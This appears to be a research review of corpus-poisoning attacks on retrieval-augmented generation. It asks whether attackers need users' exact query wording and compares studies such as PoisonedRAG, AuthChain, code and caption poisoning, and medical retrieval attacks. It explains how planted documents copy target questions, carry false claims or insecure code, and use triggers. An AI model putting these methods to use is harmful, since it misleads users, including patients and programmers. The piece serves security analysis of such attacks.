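# Whether attacks on retrieval systems need the exact wording of user queries

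## How retrieval poisoning works and what an attacker may know about queries

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity work this way, as do many company chatbots and medical assistants. The documents come from a corpus, such as Wikipedia, PubMed (a public collection of biomedical abstracts), a firm's own files or the open web. Anyone who can add a document to that corpus may be able to change the answers. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents that the system will retrieve and that will mislead it.

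A typical experiment starts from a target query, the question for which the attacker built the poisoned document. The researchers add the document to the corpus, put the same question to the system and record the answer. Attacks do very well by this measure. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) got the answer they wanted for 97% of their target questions in one test, with five planted texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones. Real users, though, ask for the same fact in their own words. The 97% figure is a sensible starting point for estimating their risk only if the attack also works on other wordings.

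Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs the exact wording of a query. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that an attack built for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" will fail when the user asks "Who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI?" In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude from experiments on medical questions that an attacker doesn't need the exact query, because questions with similar meaning or structure are enough. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker knows and different definitions of success.

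### From question to answer

The retriever scores every document in the corpus against a query and returns the k documents with the highest scores, called the top-k. Most of the retrievers discussed here compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The system usually computes the document embeddings in advance and embeds each query when it arrives. A common score is the dot product, score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d), where E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the query and the document. To compute it, the retriever multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity, the other common choice, is the dot product after scaling both embeddings to length one. The system passes the top-k documents to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

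Suppose a doctor asks such a system for the drug of choice for trigeminal neuralgia, which causes attacks of severe facial pain. The standard answer is carbamazepine. The corpus holds four genuine documents and one planted page that recommends something else, and k is three. The scores are invented.

| Document | "What is the drug of choice for trigeminal neuralgia?" | "Which medicine should I try first for trigeminal neuralgia?" |
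|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Treatment guideline | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Textbook chapter on facial pain | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Case report | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Article on migraine | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The attacker built the page for the wording in the middle column, where it ranks first. The rewording on the right lowers its score by 0.17 points and moves it down two places, but it still reaches the model because it only has to score higher than the third-best genuine document, the case report at 0.73. At 0.72 it would have dropped out, and the model would have answered from genuine documents alone. Whether the attack survives rewording therefore depends on how far the page's score falls and how well the genuine documents score.

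### Retrieval success and attack success

Zou and colleagues split the attacker's task into a retrieval condition (the planted text must reach the top-k for the target question) and a generation condition (given that text as context, the model must produce the attacker's answer). They note that the two can conflict, since a text identical to the question would score extremely well in retrieval but assert nothing. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. For each of 623 queries from two scientific and medical collections, they added five documents containing only the query. With a small pretrained embedding model as the retriever, at least one of the five reached the top ten for every query. The documents did harm by pushing genuine evidence down the ranking, but they contained no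 false claim for a model to repeat.

Evaluating an attack therefore requires two measures. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which a poisoned document reaches the top-k results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of queries for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an adapted version of the PoisonedRAG attack. On a set of questions about time-sensitive events, the planted document reached the top five in 99.9% of trials, but the model adopted its claim in only 54%.

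Their attack rates cover only the trials in which retrieval succeeded, so a reader who wants the share of all questions has to multiply them by the retrieval rate. On biomedical questions, raising the top-k from five documents to twenty increased the same attack's retrieval rate from 69.6% to 93.0%, since a longer list has room for weaker matches. But the longer list also held more genuine documents, and the model adopted the false claim in 43% of the successful retrievals instead of 56%. Despite the large gain in retrieval, the share of all questions that got a false answer only rose from about 39% to about 40%.

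Much of the evidence measures only retrieval. Xian and colleagues count an attack as successful when the poisoned document ranks in the top two results. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) measures how often planted text appears among the top results, and Sung and colleagues state that their study covers only retrieval. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes most attacks on embedding-based retrievers as developed without regard to the generated answer. More recent papers such as *ShieldRAG* (2026) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) treat both retrieval and generation as necessary for an attack to succeed. Retrieval-only results are still relevant to the question of wording, because rewording a query first affects the retrieval scores. However, they give only an upper limit on the attack success rate, and the true rate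 may be much lower.

Both conditions can be easy to meet outside the laboratory. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent twenty minutes writing a false article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). The article was titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). A curious user would type something close to that title, and the article must have had almost no competition from genuine pages. A false page about a common disease would face far more.

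### Five levels of knowledge about queries

Papers on poisoning usually describe an attack as white-box if the attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters and black-box if not. These labels don't cover what the attacker knows about the queries. In *Divide and Doubt* (2026), for example, the black-box attacker knows the question but can't see the retriever's scores, rankings or parameters. The table lists five things an attacker might know, using the trigeminal neuralgia example.

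| Level | What the attacker knows beforehand | A question the attack must still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Someone will type "What is the drug of choice for trigeminal neuralgia?" | The same sentence |
| Meaning | Someone will ask which drug to use first for trigeminal neuralgia | "Which medicine should I try first for trigeminal neuralgia?" |
| Usual format | Doctors often ask "What is the drug of choice for X?" | "What is the drug of choice for absence seizures?" |
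| Topic | Some questions will concern trigeminal neuralgia | "When does trigeminal neuralgia need surgery?" |
| Nothing | People will ask the system questions | "How long does a sprained ankle take to heal?" |

Attacks still commonly assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the query. *ToxicRAG* and *Divide and Doubt* (both September 2026) build their poison for given questions, and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) aims to force a false answer whenever a user issues one particular query. Knowing the queries makes the poisoned evidence easier to optimise, as *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes.

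An attacker may also know only some of the words in a query. Sung and colleagues gave their simulated attacker two or four words picked at random from the query. In tests on 162 long queries, the attacker got a poisoned document into the top ten 39.5% of the time with two words and 89.5% of the time with four. The retriever in this test combined plain word matching with an older statistical model of meaning, so the figures may not hold for modern embeddings.

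Knowing a query's meaning is different from knowing its format. An attacker may know what a user will ask but not how they will word it, or may know most of the wording but not the subject, such as which disease the user will ask about. An attacker who knows both can put the disease into the question template (a sentence pattern shared by questions on different subjects) and may produce exactly what a doctor types. Xian and colleagues write that queries with similar "meanings/structures" suffice, and that this requirement is easy to meet because medical queries follow standard patterns. Similar meaning and similar structure are separate assumptions, and each needs its own test.

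Ben-Tov and Sharif define three levels of attacker knowledge by the range of questions under attack. At "Knows All", the attacker has the exact words of a finite list of target queries, which in most earlier work contains only one. At "Knows What", the attacker targets a theme, such as a public figure, and has or generates a small sample of questions about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif concentrate on this level, which corresponds to topic, because people who try to manipulate search results normally know their audience's interests but not its phrasing. At "Knows (Almost) Nothing", the targets range from politics to finance and art, but the attacker still gets a sample of queries to work from, hence the "almost". The scheme has no separate level for meaning or format, although one could treat all the paraphrases of a single question as a very narrow theme.

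The MIRAGE paper classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about queries. Instance-level knowledge is the exact query string, and topic-level knowledge is a predefined set or category of queries on which to tune the document. Chen and colleagues say their own attack needs neither. This is right in one sense, because their program generates its own practice questions and they measure success on held-out queries that the attacker never sees. But the attacker still chooses which fact or document to falsify, and the held-out queries concern that document. On the five-level scale, the attacker therefore knows the queries' meaning or topic, which is far more than knowing nothing.

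The same attack can therefore have different labels in different papers. A 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, tuned on sample queries and aimed at users in general, falls under "Knows (Almost) Nothing" in Ben-Tov and Sharif's scheme but under topic-level knowledge in the MIRAGE paper. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides attacks more coarsely, into those on a fixed query and those tuned to a whole distribution of queries, and puts both GASLITE and MIRAGE in the second group.

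Some attacks work only when the query contains a secret trigger, so the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) classes them as backdoor attacks, separate from corpus poisoning. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used optimisation to find a trigger string and inserted it into users' instructions; retrieval succeeded in 82% of cases and the complete attack in 63%. *TrojanRAG* (2024) also pairs triggers in the query with planted texts, while *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) trains the association into the retriever itself. In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker appends text to whatever the user typed, and so needs no advance knowledge of the query. The user's own phrasing matters little in these attacks. The difficulty is getting the trigger into the query, which the MIRAGE paper considers rarely feasible in open settings.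 The attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger if people type it anyway. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, use ordinary names such as "LeBron James", and Xue and colleagues use families of political terms. Attacks with such triggers rely on the topic of the query, so they belong with other topic-level attacks.

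## The view that knowing a question's meaning is enough

On this view, an attacker who knows what users will ask does not need to know how they will word it. The attacker words the question in some natural way and builds the poisoned document for that wording. The user's query is then a paraphrase of the attacker's version, with the same answer. Researchers can test this view by building a document for one wording of a question and trying it on another. If the attack works almost as well on the second wording, knowing the meaning is nearly as good as knowing the exact words.

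Five papers from 2024 to 2026 report such tests outside medicine, and in all five the attack kept most of its success. Xian and colleagues ran a similar test on medical questions. The paper introducing the Confundo attack reports a contrary result.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues released PoisonedRAG in 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In the black-box version, each poisoned document begins with the target query, copied word for word to meet the retrieval condition. A false passage of about 30 words follows, written by a language model to support the attacker's answer and so meet the generation condition. The white-box version replaces the copied query with text tuned using the retriever's parameters.

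An attack that copies the user's question seems likely to depend heavily on exact wording, so it is a demanding test of this view. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections, Natural Questions (the source of the 97% result), HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The last two have larger corpora, with about 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia and 8.8 million from the web. The researchers again planted five documents for each question. A retriever called Contriever passed the top five texts to PaLM 2, a Google language model. Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

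They then tested paraphrasing as a defence, since the planted documents might no longer match if the system reworded each question before searching. They had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of every target query and left the planted documents unchanged. The paper's example is almost identical to the rewording of the OpenAI question that Xue and colleagues expect to defeat an attack.

The table gives the results for the black-box version. It also includes a control in which Zou and colleagues planted the false passages without the copied question and asked the original questions. They planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so their retrieval score is the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

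| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, original wording | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| ASR, paraphrases | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| ASR, no copied question | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Planted share of top five, original wording | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Planted share of top five, paraphrases | 83% | 100% | 70% |
| Planted share of top five, no copied question | 48% | 99% | 36% |

Rewording the queries lowered the attack's success rate by 10, 6 and 12 percentage points, so it is a poor defence, as Zou and colleagues concluded. The white-box version was tuned to the exact query but held up about as well, with its success rate falling from 97% to 93%, from 94% to 86% and from 90% to 81%.

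The control shows that the copied wording raised the ASR by 28 points on Natural Questions and 34 on MS MARCO, mostly by getting more planted texts into the top five. It added nothing on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions usually combine several facts, so genuine texts probably match them only in part and rarely outrank a passage written to answer the whole question.

The copied question also helped when the user worded it differently. On Natural Questions, the full documents succeeded for 87% of paraphrases, while the bare passages succeeded for 69% of original questions. On MS MARCO, the figures were 79% and 57%. By this rough comparison, a copied question kept nearly two thirds of its benefit when its wording differed from the user's. The comparison is rough because the bare passages were not tested on the paraphrases. GPT-4 also saw the original question when it wrote those passages and probably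 reused its main terms.

Planting five documents helped the attack survive paraphrasing. On MS MARCO, paraphrasing reduced the average number of planted texts in the top five from about 4.5 to 3.5. Zou and colleagues found that the model gave the attacker's answer to 44% of MS MARCO questions when one of the five texts was planted, 84% when three were, and 99% when all five were. An attacker with several planted texts in the top five can therefore lose one to rewording and still succeed most of the time, while an attacker who planted only one document has none to spare.

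### One document that doesn't copy the question

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) tests this harder case with an attack called AuthChain, which plants one document per question. A language model writes the document to cover the things the question names and the relations between them, without copying the question, and adds signs of authority such as an institution's endorsement. The experiments use the same 300 questions and retriever as PoisonedRAG. Six language models write answers from the top five retrieved texts.

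For comparison, the researchers planted one PoisonedRAG document per question, which included a copy of the question. Both kinds of document reached the top five almost every time, as the table shows.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success rate, one PoisonedRAG document | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Retrieval success rate, AuthChain | 94% | 98% | 91% |
| AuthChain's ASR with GPT-4, original wording | 75% | 86% | 84% |
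| AuthChain's ASR with GPT-4, paraphrases | 74% | 91% | 82% |
| AuthChain's mean ASR over six models, original wording | 77.8% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| AuthChain's mean ASR over six models, paraphrases | 75.5% | 88.7% | 78.5% |

In PoisonedRAG, documents that repeated the user's exact question scored only two or three points higher on retrieval than documents that merely covered what it was about. This is good evidence for the view because it separates the effect of wording from the effect of content more cleanly than a paraphrase test does.

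Paraphrasing made little difference to the attack success rate. The largest fall was from 85% to 79%, for Llama 3 70B on MS MARCO. Each collection has only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points reflects only a few questions, and the rise from 86% to 91% for GPT-4 on HotpotQA is not good evidence that rewording helps the attacker.

Other changes to the set-up mattered far more than wording. With GPT-4 as the answering model, Zou and colleagues reached attack success rates (ASRs) of 97%, 93% and 92% on the three collections using five documents per question. In the AuthChain experiments, a single document of the same kind reached 51%, 49% and 41%. The AuthChain researchers also placed three rounds of related dialogue before the target query, which the user then asked in its original words. With GPT-3.5, AuthChain's ASR dropped from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions, from 90% to 61% on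 HotpotQA and from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO. These drops were larger than those caused by rewording the question. The researchers suggest that the earlier turns may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

### Systems that write code

Programmers also use RAG to fetch existing code as a model for new code. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) assume that the attacker anticipates a programming task, such as downloading a log file, but doesn't necessarily know how a programmer will word the request. The attacker plants a code sample that performs the task but contains a chosen security weakness, and succeeds if the code the system generates has the same weakness.

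The researchers planted 85 samples, one per task, among 12,053 clean entries. A retriever picked candidates, a second model rescored them against the query, and the top three went to the language model. The researchers then reworded all 85 queries without changing the planted samples. The average similarity between query and planted sample fell from 0.772 to 0.724, but all 85 samples stayed in the top three, much as the planted page did in the trigeminal neuralgia example.

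Successes fell from 79 to 78 of the 85 tasks. The test used only one language model, Code Llama 13B. The corpus was hundreds of times smaller than those in the PoisonedRAG experiments, so fewer other samples could displace a planted one that lost some similarity. Code Llama also often writes insecure code unaided. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted samples with clean versions, 25 of the 85 outputs still had the weakness in question, so the 79 successes can't all be attributed to the attack. This affects how dangerous the attack is more than it affects the finding about rewording, since the perfect retrieval result doesn't depend on what code the model writes.

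In a further experiment in the same paper, Gadey and colleagues used 50 programming tasks that the attacker had not anticipated, although they covered the same kinds of weakness. Planted samples reached the top three for only 8 of them, and 6 of those 8 produced the weakness. The samples worked much better after a change of wording than after a change of task, as one would expect if retrieval depends mainly on meaning.

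### Systems that search images and captions

Two papers from 2026 examine attacks on corpora of images paired with text. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, March 2026) describes a black-box attack that plants false captions and leaves the images unchanged. A language model wrote one false caption for each question, using a prompt that included the exact question. Edemacu and Shokri thought the captions might be fitted too closely to the original wording, so they used a separate model call to reword each question once and reran the attack with the same captions.

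Their experiment used the most questions of the five, with 230 from the MultimodalQA collection and 2,511 from WebQA. They combined four retrievers with two answering models. The table shows three of the sixteen results.

| Collection, retriever and answering model | False caption retrieved, original → paraphrase | ASR, original → paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP, BLIP-2 | 86.5% → 86.1% | 91.6% → 87.1% |
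| MultimodalQA, CLIP, BLIP-2 | 40.4% → 40.9% | 50.0% → 48.5% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP, BLIP-2 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 66.7% → 62.9% |

Rewording never changed the retrieval success rate by more than 1.3 points in any combination. The attack success rate fell in fifteen of the sixteen combinations, but never by more than 4.5 points. Drops this small would mean little in a test of 100 questions, but with 2,511 questions and a drop in every WebQA combination, rewording does seem to weaken the attack slightly.

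The ASR figures overstate the attack's success. In two of the three rows, the ASR is higher than the rate at which the system retrieved the false caption. With SigLIP on WebQA the gap is wider, at 25.4% against 11.4%. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears in the false caption, so a short answer can presumably match by chance even if the model never saw the caption. The retrieval figures don't have this problem, so they are better evidence here.

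The small losses also seem to arise mainly after retrieval. PoisonedRAG showed the same thing on HotpotQA, where planted texts filled all five places before and after paraphrasing but the attack success rate still fell by six points. Zou and colleagues suspect that copying the question into a planted text helps it influence the model's answer as well as get retrieved. If so, the text may be slightly less effective when the user's question no longer matches the copy at its start. This could explain the losses in Edemacu and Shokri's test only if captions written for one phrasing fit another slightly less well.

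*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes an attack on systems whose users submit a photograph with a question about it. The attacker plants unrelated images with small pixel changes that raise their ranking, and the system writes the captions itself. The attack is white-box, tuned against the retriever. Its aim is more modest than that of the other attacks, because the attacker doesn't choose the wrong answer. Ju and colleagues count a success when the system retrieves a planted image and gives a wrong answer to a question that it got right with a clean corpus.

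To test rewording, Ju and colleagues wrote two new versions of each question whose attack had succeeded and reused the planted images. On average, 84.4% of the attacks still worked. The rate, averaged over four answering models, ranged from 74.2% to 96.5% depending on the retriever and the method of scoring answers.

These percentages cover only attacks that succeeded on the original question, so they are not overall attack success rates. The original success rate averaged 77.6%. Multiplying each retriever's original rate by its retention rate gives an average of about 66% after rewording. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since a few attacks that failed on the original question might succeed on a new version. Some individual results also rest on very few cases. One combination of retriever and answering model had only 24 successful attacks on the original questions.

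Even so, this is a larger loss than in the AuthChain, code or caption tests, and it occurred under conditions that favoured the attacker. The photograph stayed the same, and the retriever gave it as much weight as the text, so rewording changed only half of the query. The attack had its highest original ASR with the UniIR retriever, at 85% to 93%, and kept more than 90% of those successes. With SigLIP it started at 66% to 71% and kept about three quarters. This is probably because an attack that succeeds by a wide margin on the original wording can lose some of that margin when the query is reworded and still succeed.

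### Which rewordings the tests cover

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for PoisonedRAG, and a smaller OpenAI model wrote them for the caption attack. Edemacu and Shokri instructed their model to preserve the exact meaning, keep every constraint and make the question neither more nor less specific, and they set it to vary its output little. These instructions are sensible for a controlled test, but they produce tidy paraphrases that change the sentence structure and replace common words with synonyms, while tending to keep names and technical terms. For example, a paraphrase may change "CEO" to "Chief Executive Officer" but keeps "OpenAI".

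For a retriever, the terms that survive rewording may be the most informative part of the question. The tests therefore support a claim about questions that name the disease, such as "Which medicine should I try first for trigeminal neuralgia?" They provide much less evidence about a patient who asks what doctors give people for stabbing pains on one side of the face. That patient may want the same answer, but the question shares hardly any words with the target query, and the retriever has to infer the disease. People also misspell names, use abbreviations and add details about themselves. A test on questions that many people had written for the same need would show how much of the transfer depends on the shared terms.

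All five tests also begin with a question that the attacker has already chosen. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, for instance, 87% is the share of paraphrases of 100 known questions that got the false answer. It does not measure how often the attack would succeed across all the questions people ask the system, or how well an attacker could predict those questions. An attacker may easily predict that someone will ask who heads a well-known company or how a common disease is usually treated. Predicting the specific question that one doctor will ask about one patient is much harder.

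## The study of medical retrieval and its paraphrase test

Xian and colleagues claim more than the five papers on general questions, code and images. They hold that queries with similar "meanings/structures" are enough for an attack on a medical system. They tested paraphrases and found that most of the attack's success remained. They did not test structure, although one of their experiments at first appears to.

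### How the attack and the experiment work

As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker copies a target query and appends the text that the system is meant to retrieve. But Xian and colleagues wanted to know how easily an attacker can get arbitrary text retrieved, so most of their appended texts are unrelated to the question. They call this "universal" poisoning because of the range of texts an attacker can append, but each document in the study still has its own target query.

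The researchers appended five kinds of text. One contained invented personal details, such as a student's name, email address and phone number. Another contained made-up medical diagnoses. The other three were false passages like those used in PoisonedRAG, written for general questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. One of these passages included the false claim that the Dutch celebrate their national holiday in purple. The researchers made three texts of each kind and averaged the results.

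The questions, corpora and retrievers came from a medical benchmark that Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. The benchmark is also called MIRAGE but is unrelated to the attack of that name. Of its five question sets, MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA contain examination questions, and PubMedQA and BioASQ contain questions about research findings.

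Xian and colleagues used three corpora from the benchmark:

- 18 medical textbooks, cut into about 126,000 passages
- StatPearls, a clinical reference work, cut into about 301,000 passages
- a random sample of about 2 million PubMed abstracts, roughly a twelfth of the benchmark's PubMed collection

They also used three retrievers that compare embeddings. Contriever is the general-purpose retriever from the PoisonedRAG experiments. SPECTER is made for scientific papers, and MedCPT is made for biomedical text. Three corpora, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of appended text give 225 combinations.

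The study counted an attack as successful if the poisoned document ranked first or second for its query. This is a strict standard, since Xiong and colleagues pass 32 passages to the language model by default. An attack that placed its document tenth would count as a failure in the study, but the document would still reach the model in a system like theirs.

Xian and colleagues generated no answers, so they could not report an attack success rate. This matters more here than in most retrieval-only studies because only one of the five kinds of text, the invented diagnoses, is medical. If a user asks whether gut bacteria are linked to depression and the system retrieves a copy of that question followed by a student's phone number, exposing the number is a harm, but the model has no new reason to give a wrong medical answer. The study's figures therefore can't be read as rates of false medical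 advice.

### Results with the exact question

When users typed the exact question that the attacker had copied, the retrieval success rate averaged 84% across the 225 combinations and ranged from 58% to 100%. Counting only documents ranked first, instead of first or second, made little difference, and the lowest rate fell only to 56%. So a poisoned document that reached the top two had usually outranked every genuine passage. Xian and colleagues attribute the high rates to the geometry of embeddings and base a detector on the same idea.

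The table averages the results over the three corpora and the five kinds of text. Question lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Question set | Questions | Average length | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 63 | 76% | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 26 | 75% | 81% | 64% | 73% |
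| PubMedQA | 500 | 24 | 94% | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| BioASQ | 618 | 17 | 90% | 92% | 60% | 81% |

Xian and colleagues describe the rates as similar across retrievers. That is true for MedQA, but on BioASQ Contriever's rate is at least 30 points lower than those of the other two.

The researchers also single out PubMedQA for its consistently high success rates, which they suggest arise because its questions are much longer than the others, so the appended text hardly changes the overall meaning. But in their own table, PubMedQA questions average only 24 tokens, against 63 for MMLU-Med, which has lower rates. The explanation would fit MedQA, which has by far the longest questions and near-perfect results, so the researchers may have written the wrong name. Even then, length would explain only part of the pattern. With Contriever, success rises with question length almost without exception, but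 with MedCPT, the success rate is 14 points higher on the 17-token BioASQ questions than on the 63-token MMLU-Med questions. How well the genuine passages match a question presumably matters too.

With MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 results for StatPearls match the corresponding results for PubMed to two decimal places. So many matches are surprising, because StatPearls is a clinical reference work and the PubMed corpus is a sample of research abstracts more than six times its size. It is safer not to count the two sets of results as independent evidence that the attack works equally well on any corpus.

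The researchers repeated the exact-question test on legal questions from the Australian Open Legal QA collection. They kept the personal details and the passages from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and had a GPT model write two kinds of legal text. The retrieval success rate ranged from 78% to 92%. Their printed example is a question about how Smith v The State of New South Wales clarified when police may search someone without a warrant. A paraphrase of such a question would probably keep the case name, which should help the system retrieve the poisoned document, but the researchers did not test reworded legal questions.

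### Results with reworded questions

The paraphrase test used the textbook corpus and three of the five question sets. GPT-4 reworded the queries, while the poisoned documents still began with the original questions. Xian and colleagues report a retrieval success rate of 80% "over most cases" and conclude that an attacker needs to know only a paraphrase of each query. The table compares these results with those for the exact questions, all in percentages. The column headings name the kind of text appended to the question.

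| Questions and retriever | Personal details | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Diagnosis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med, MedCPT | 78 → 76 | 82 → 72 | 83 → 61 | 81 → 52 | 85 → 64 | 82 → 65 |
| MMLU-Med, SPECTER | 95 → 79 | 75 → 75 | 84 → 54 | 95 → 84 | 80 → 72 | 86 → 73 |
| MMLU-Med, Contriever | 82 → 57 | 81 → 75 | 83 → 64 | 84 → 85 | 81 → 70 | 82 → 70 |
| MedQA, MedCPT | 98 → 98 | 99 → 97 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 97 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 97 |
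| MedQA, SPECTER | 99 → 97 | 99 → 86 | 97 → 87 | 99 → 97 | 99 → 91 | 99 → 92 |
| MedQA, Contriever | 100 → 90 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 90 | 100 → 92 |
| PubMedQA, MedCPT | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 99 → 92 | 98 → 95 | 97 → 91 | 98 → 94 |
| PubMedQA, SPECTER | 92 → 94 | 86 → 80 | 95 → 85 | 93 → 98 | 94 → 82 | 92 → 88 |
| PubMedQA, Contriever | 80 → 97 | 82 → 98 | 84 → 98 | 81 → 98 | 83 → 92 | 82 → 97 |

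Over all 45 pairs, the mean retrieval success rate fell from 91% to 85%. The rate fell in 34 pairs, stayed the same in three and rose in eight. This six-point loss is small, which is good evidence that copying a question helps the attacker even when the user words it differently. In one respect this is a harder test than PoisonedRAG's, where the false passages were fairly often retrieved even without the copied question. A passage about Dutch holiday clothes contains nothing that matches a medical query, so retrieval here depended almost entirely on the copied question.

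The mean fell much more for MMLU-Med, from 83% to 69%, than for MedQA, from 99% to 94%. For PubMedQA, it rose from 91% to 93%. The statement that most results reach 80% is correct, since 32 of the 45 do, but all 13 that miss it are among the 15 for MMLU-Med.

The attack's worst individual results are also for MMLU-Med. Its success rate fell from 81% to 52% with MedCPT and the HotpotQA text, and from 84% to 54% with SPECTER and the Natural Questions text. In both cases, rewording eliminated more than a third of the attack's successes. MedCPT had the largest average drop on MMLU-Med. It is the retriever made for biomedical text, so it is a natural choice for a medical system.

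In the exact-question test, the results for the three texts of each kind had standard deviations of up to seven points, so a change of two or three points in a single cell means little. Results on MMLU-Med fell in 13 of 15 pairs, mostly by more than this.

The rise for PubMedQA comes entirely from Contriever, whose mean went up from 82% to 97%, while the rate with the other two retrievers fell by about four points. A poisoned document that copies a question word for word should normally match that question better than it matches a paraphrase. Rewording the question can raise the document's rank only if the scores of the genuine passages fall even further. That could happen, but such a large rise with only one retriever is strange, and some unreported difference between the two tests would explain it just as well. Xian and colleagues don't comment on it. Without those five pairs, the overall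 mean falls from 92% to 84%.

The results for invented diagnoses are the most relevant to medical advice. Their mean fell from 91% to 83%, again with the largest losses on MMLU-Med.

### Which questions and systems the paraphrase test covers

The attack kept nearly all of its success on MedQA when the questions were paraphrased, but MedQA's questions are the ones an attacker is least likely to foresee. A typical example describes a 65-year-old man with chest pain, lists his existing conditions, medicines, pulse, blood pressure and test results, and then asks which drug to add. A paraphrase keeps nearly all of these clinical details, so the retriever still has plenty to match. However, the attacker would have to know the patient's history to know such a question "up to rephrasing".

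Short, general questions are easier to guess, such as this one from BioASQ: "Is there any association between the human gut microbiome and depression?" But the paraphrase test leaves out BioASQ, which has the shortest questions, and MedMCQA, which had the lowest success rate with exact wording. Together they contain 63% of the questions in the five sets. With Contriever on the textbook corpus, the exact-question rates for these two sets were only 62% and 65%. If rewording lowered them by 12 points, as it did for MMLU-Med with the same retriever, the attack would succeed about half the time. With the other two retrievers, the exact-question rate on BioASQ is much higher, so the result there could be quite different.

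The choice of corpus probably also inflates the attack's success rate. With exact wording, the average success rate was 87% on the textbooks and 83% on each of the other two corpora. The textbooks are a poor source for research questions. Xiong and colleagues found that textbooks helped language models only with examination questions, whereas retrieval from PubMed with MedCPT raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PubMedQA from 36% to 66%. A poisoned document aimed at a PubMedQA question therefore competes with less relevant passages in the textbooks than in PubMed. Consistent with this, the average success rate for exact PubMedQA questions was 91% on the textbooks and 85% on the PubMed sample.

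A paraphrase test on PubMed would also be more informative because the attack would be more realistic there. Xian and colleagues defend their assumption that an attacker can add documents by noting that PubMed is public and that medical systems often use it. Adding a page to one of 18 published textbooks would be much harder.

All three retrievers in the study compare embeddings. The benchmark also includes BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Rewording would probably matter more with BM25, since a synonym breaks the match. Xian and colleagues left it out, and cite the benchmark for the view that such methods do worse than embeddings in health care, but the benchmark's results don't support this. With PubMed as the corpus, GPT-3.5 answered 69.2% of questions correctly using BM25, 69.4% using MedCPT, 68.2% using Contriever and 64.4% using SPECTER,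 averaged over the five sets. Xiong and colleagues name BM25 and MedCPT as the best single retrievers and get their best average result on PubMed by combining the two. A medical system might well use keyword matching, alone or with embeddings, and the study doesn't show how well the attack would work on reworded queries there.

### The test with 100 synthetic questions

In the paraphrase test, the attacker still starts from the real question. To argue that the attacker doesn't need it, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions modelled on those in MedMCQA. They built poisoned documents from these questions and tested them on the PubMed corpus with Contriever. The retrieval success rate was 92%.

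As the researchers describe the test, they built each document from a synthetic question and retrieved it with that same question, so this is another exact-wording test with a new set of questions. If real questions had retrieved these documents, that would be strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need the users' queries.

Suppose GPT-4 writes "What is the drug of choice for absence seizures?" and the attacker builds a document from it. The test gives the retriever the same question and checks whether the document comes back. It doesn't include a reworded question about absence seizures, which would test meaning, or "What is the drug of choice for trigeminal neuralgia?", which would test structure. No experiment in the study tests structure by itself.

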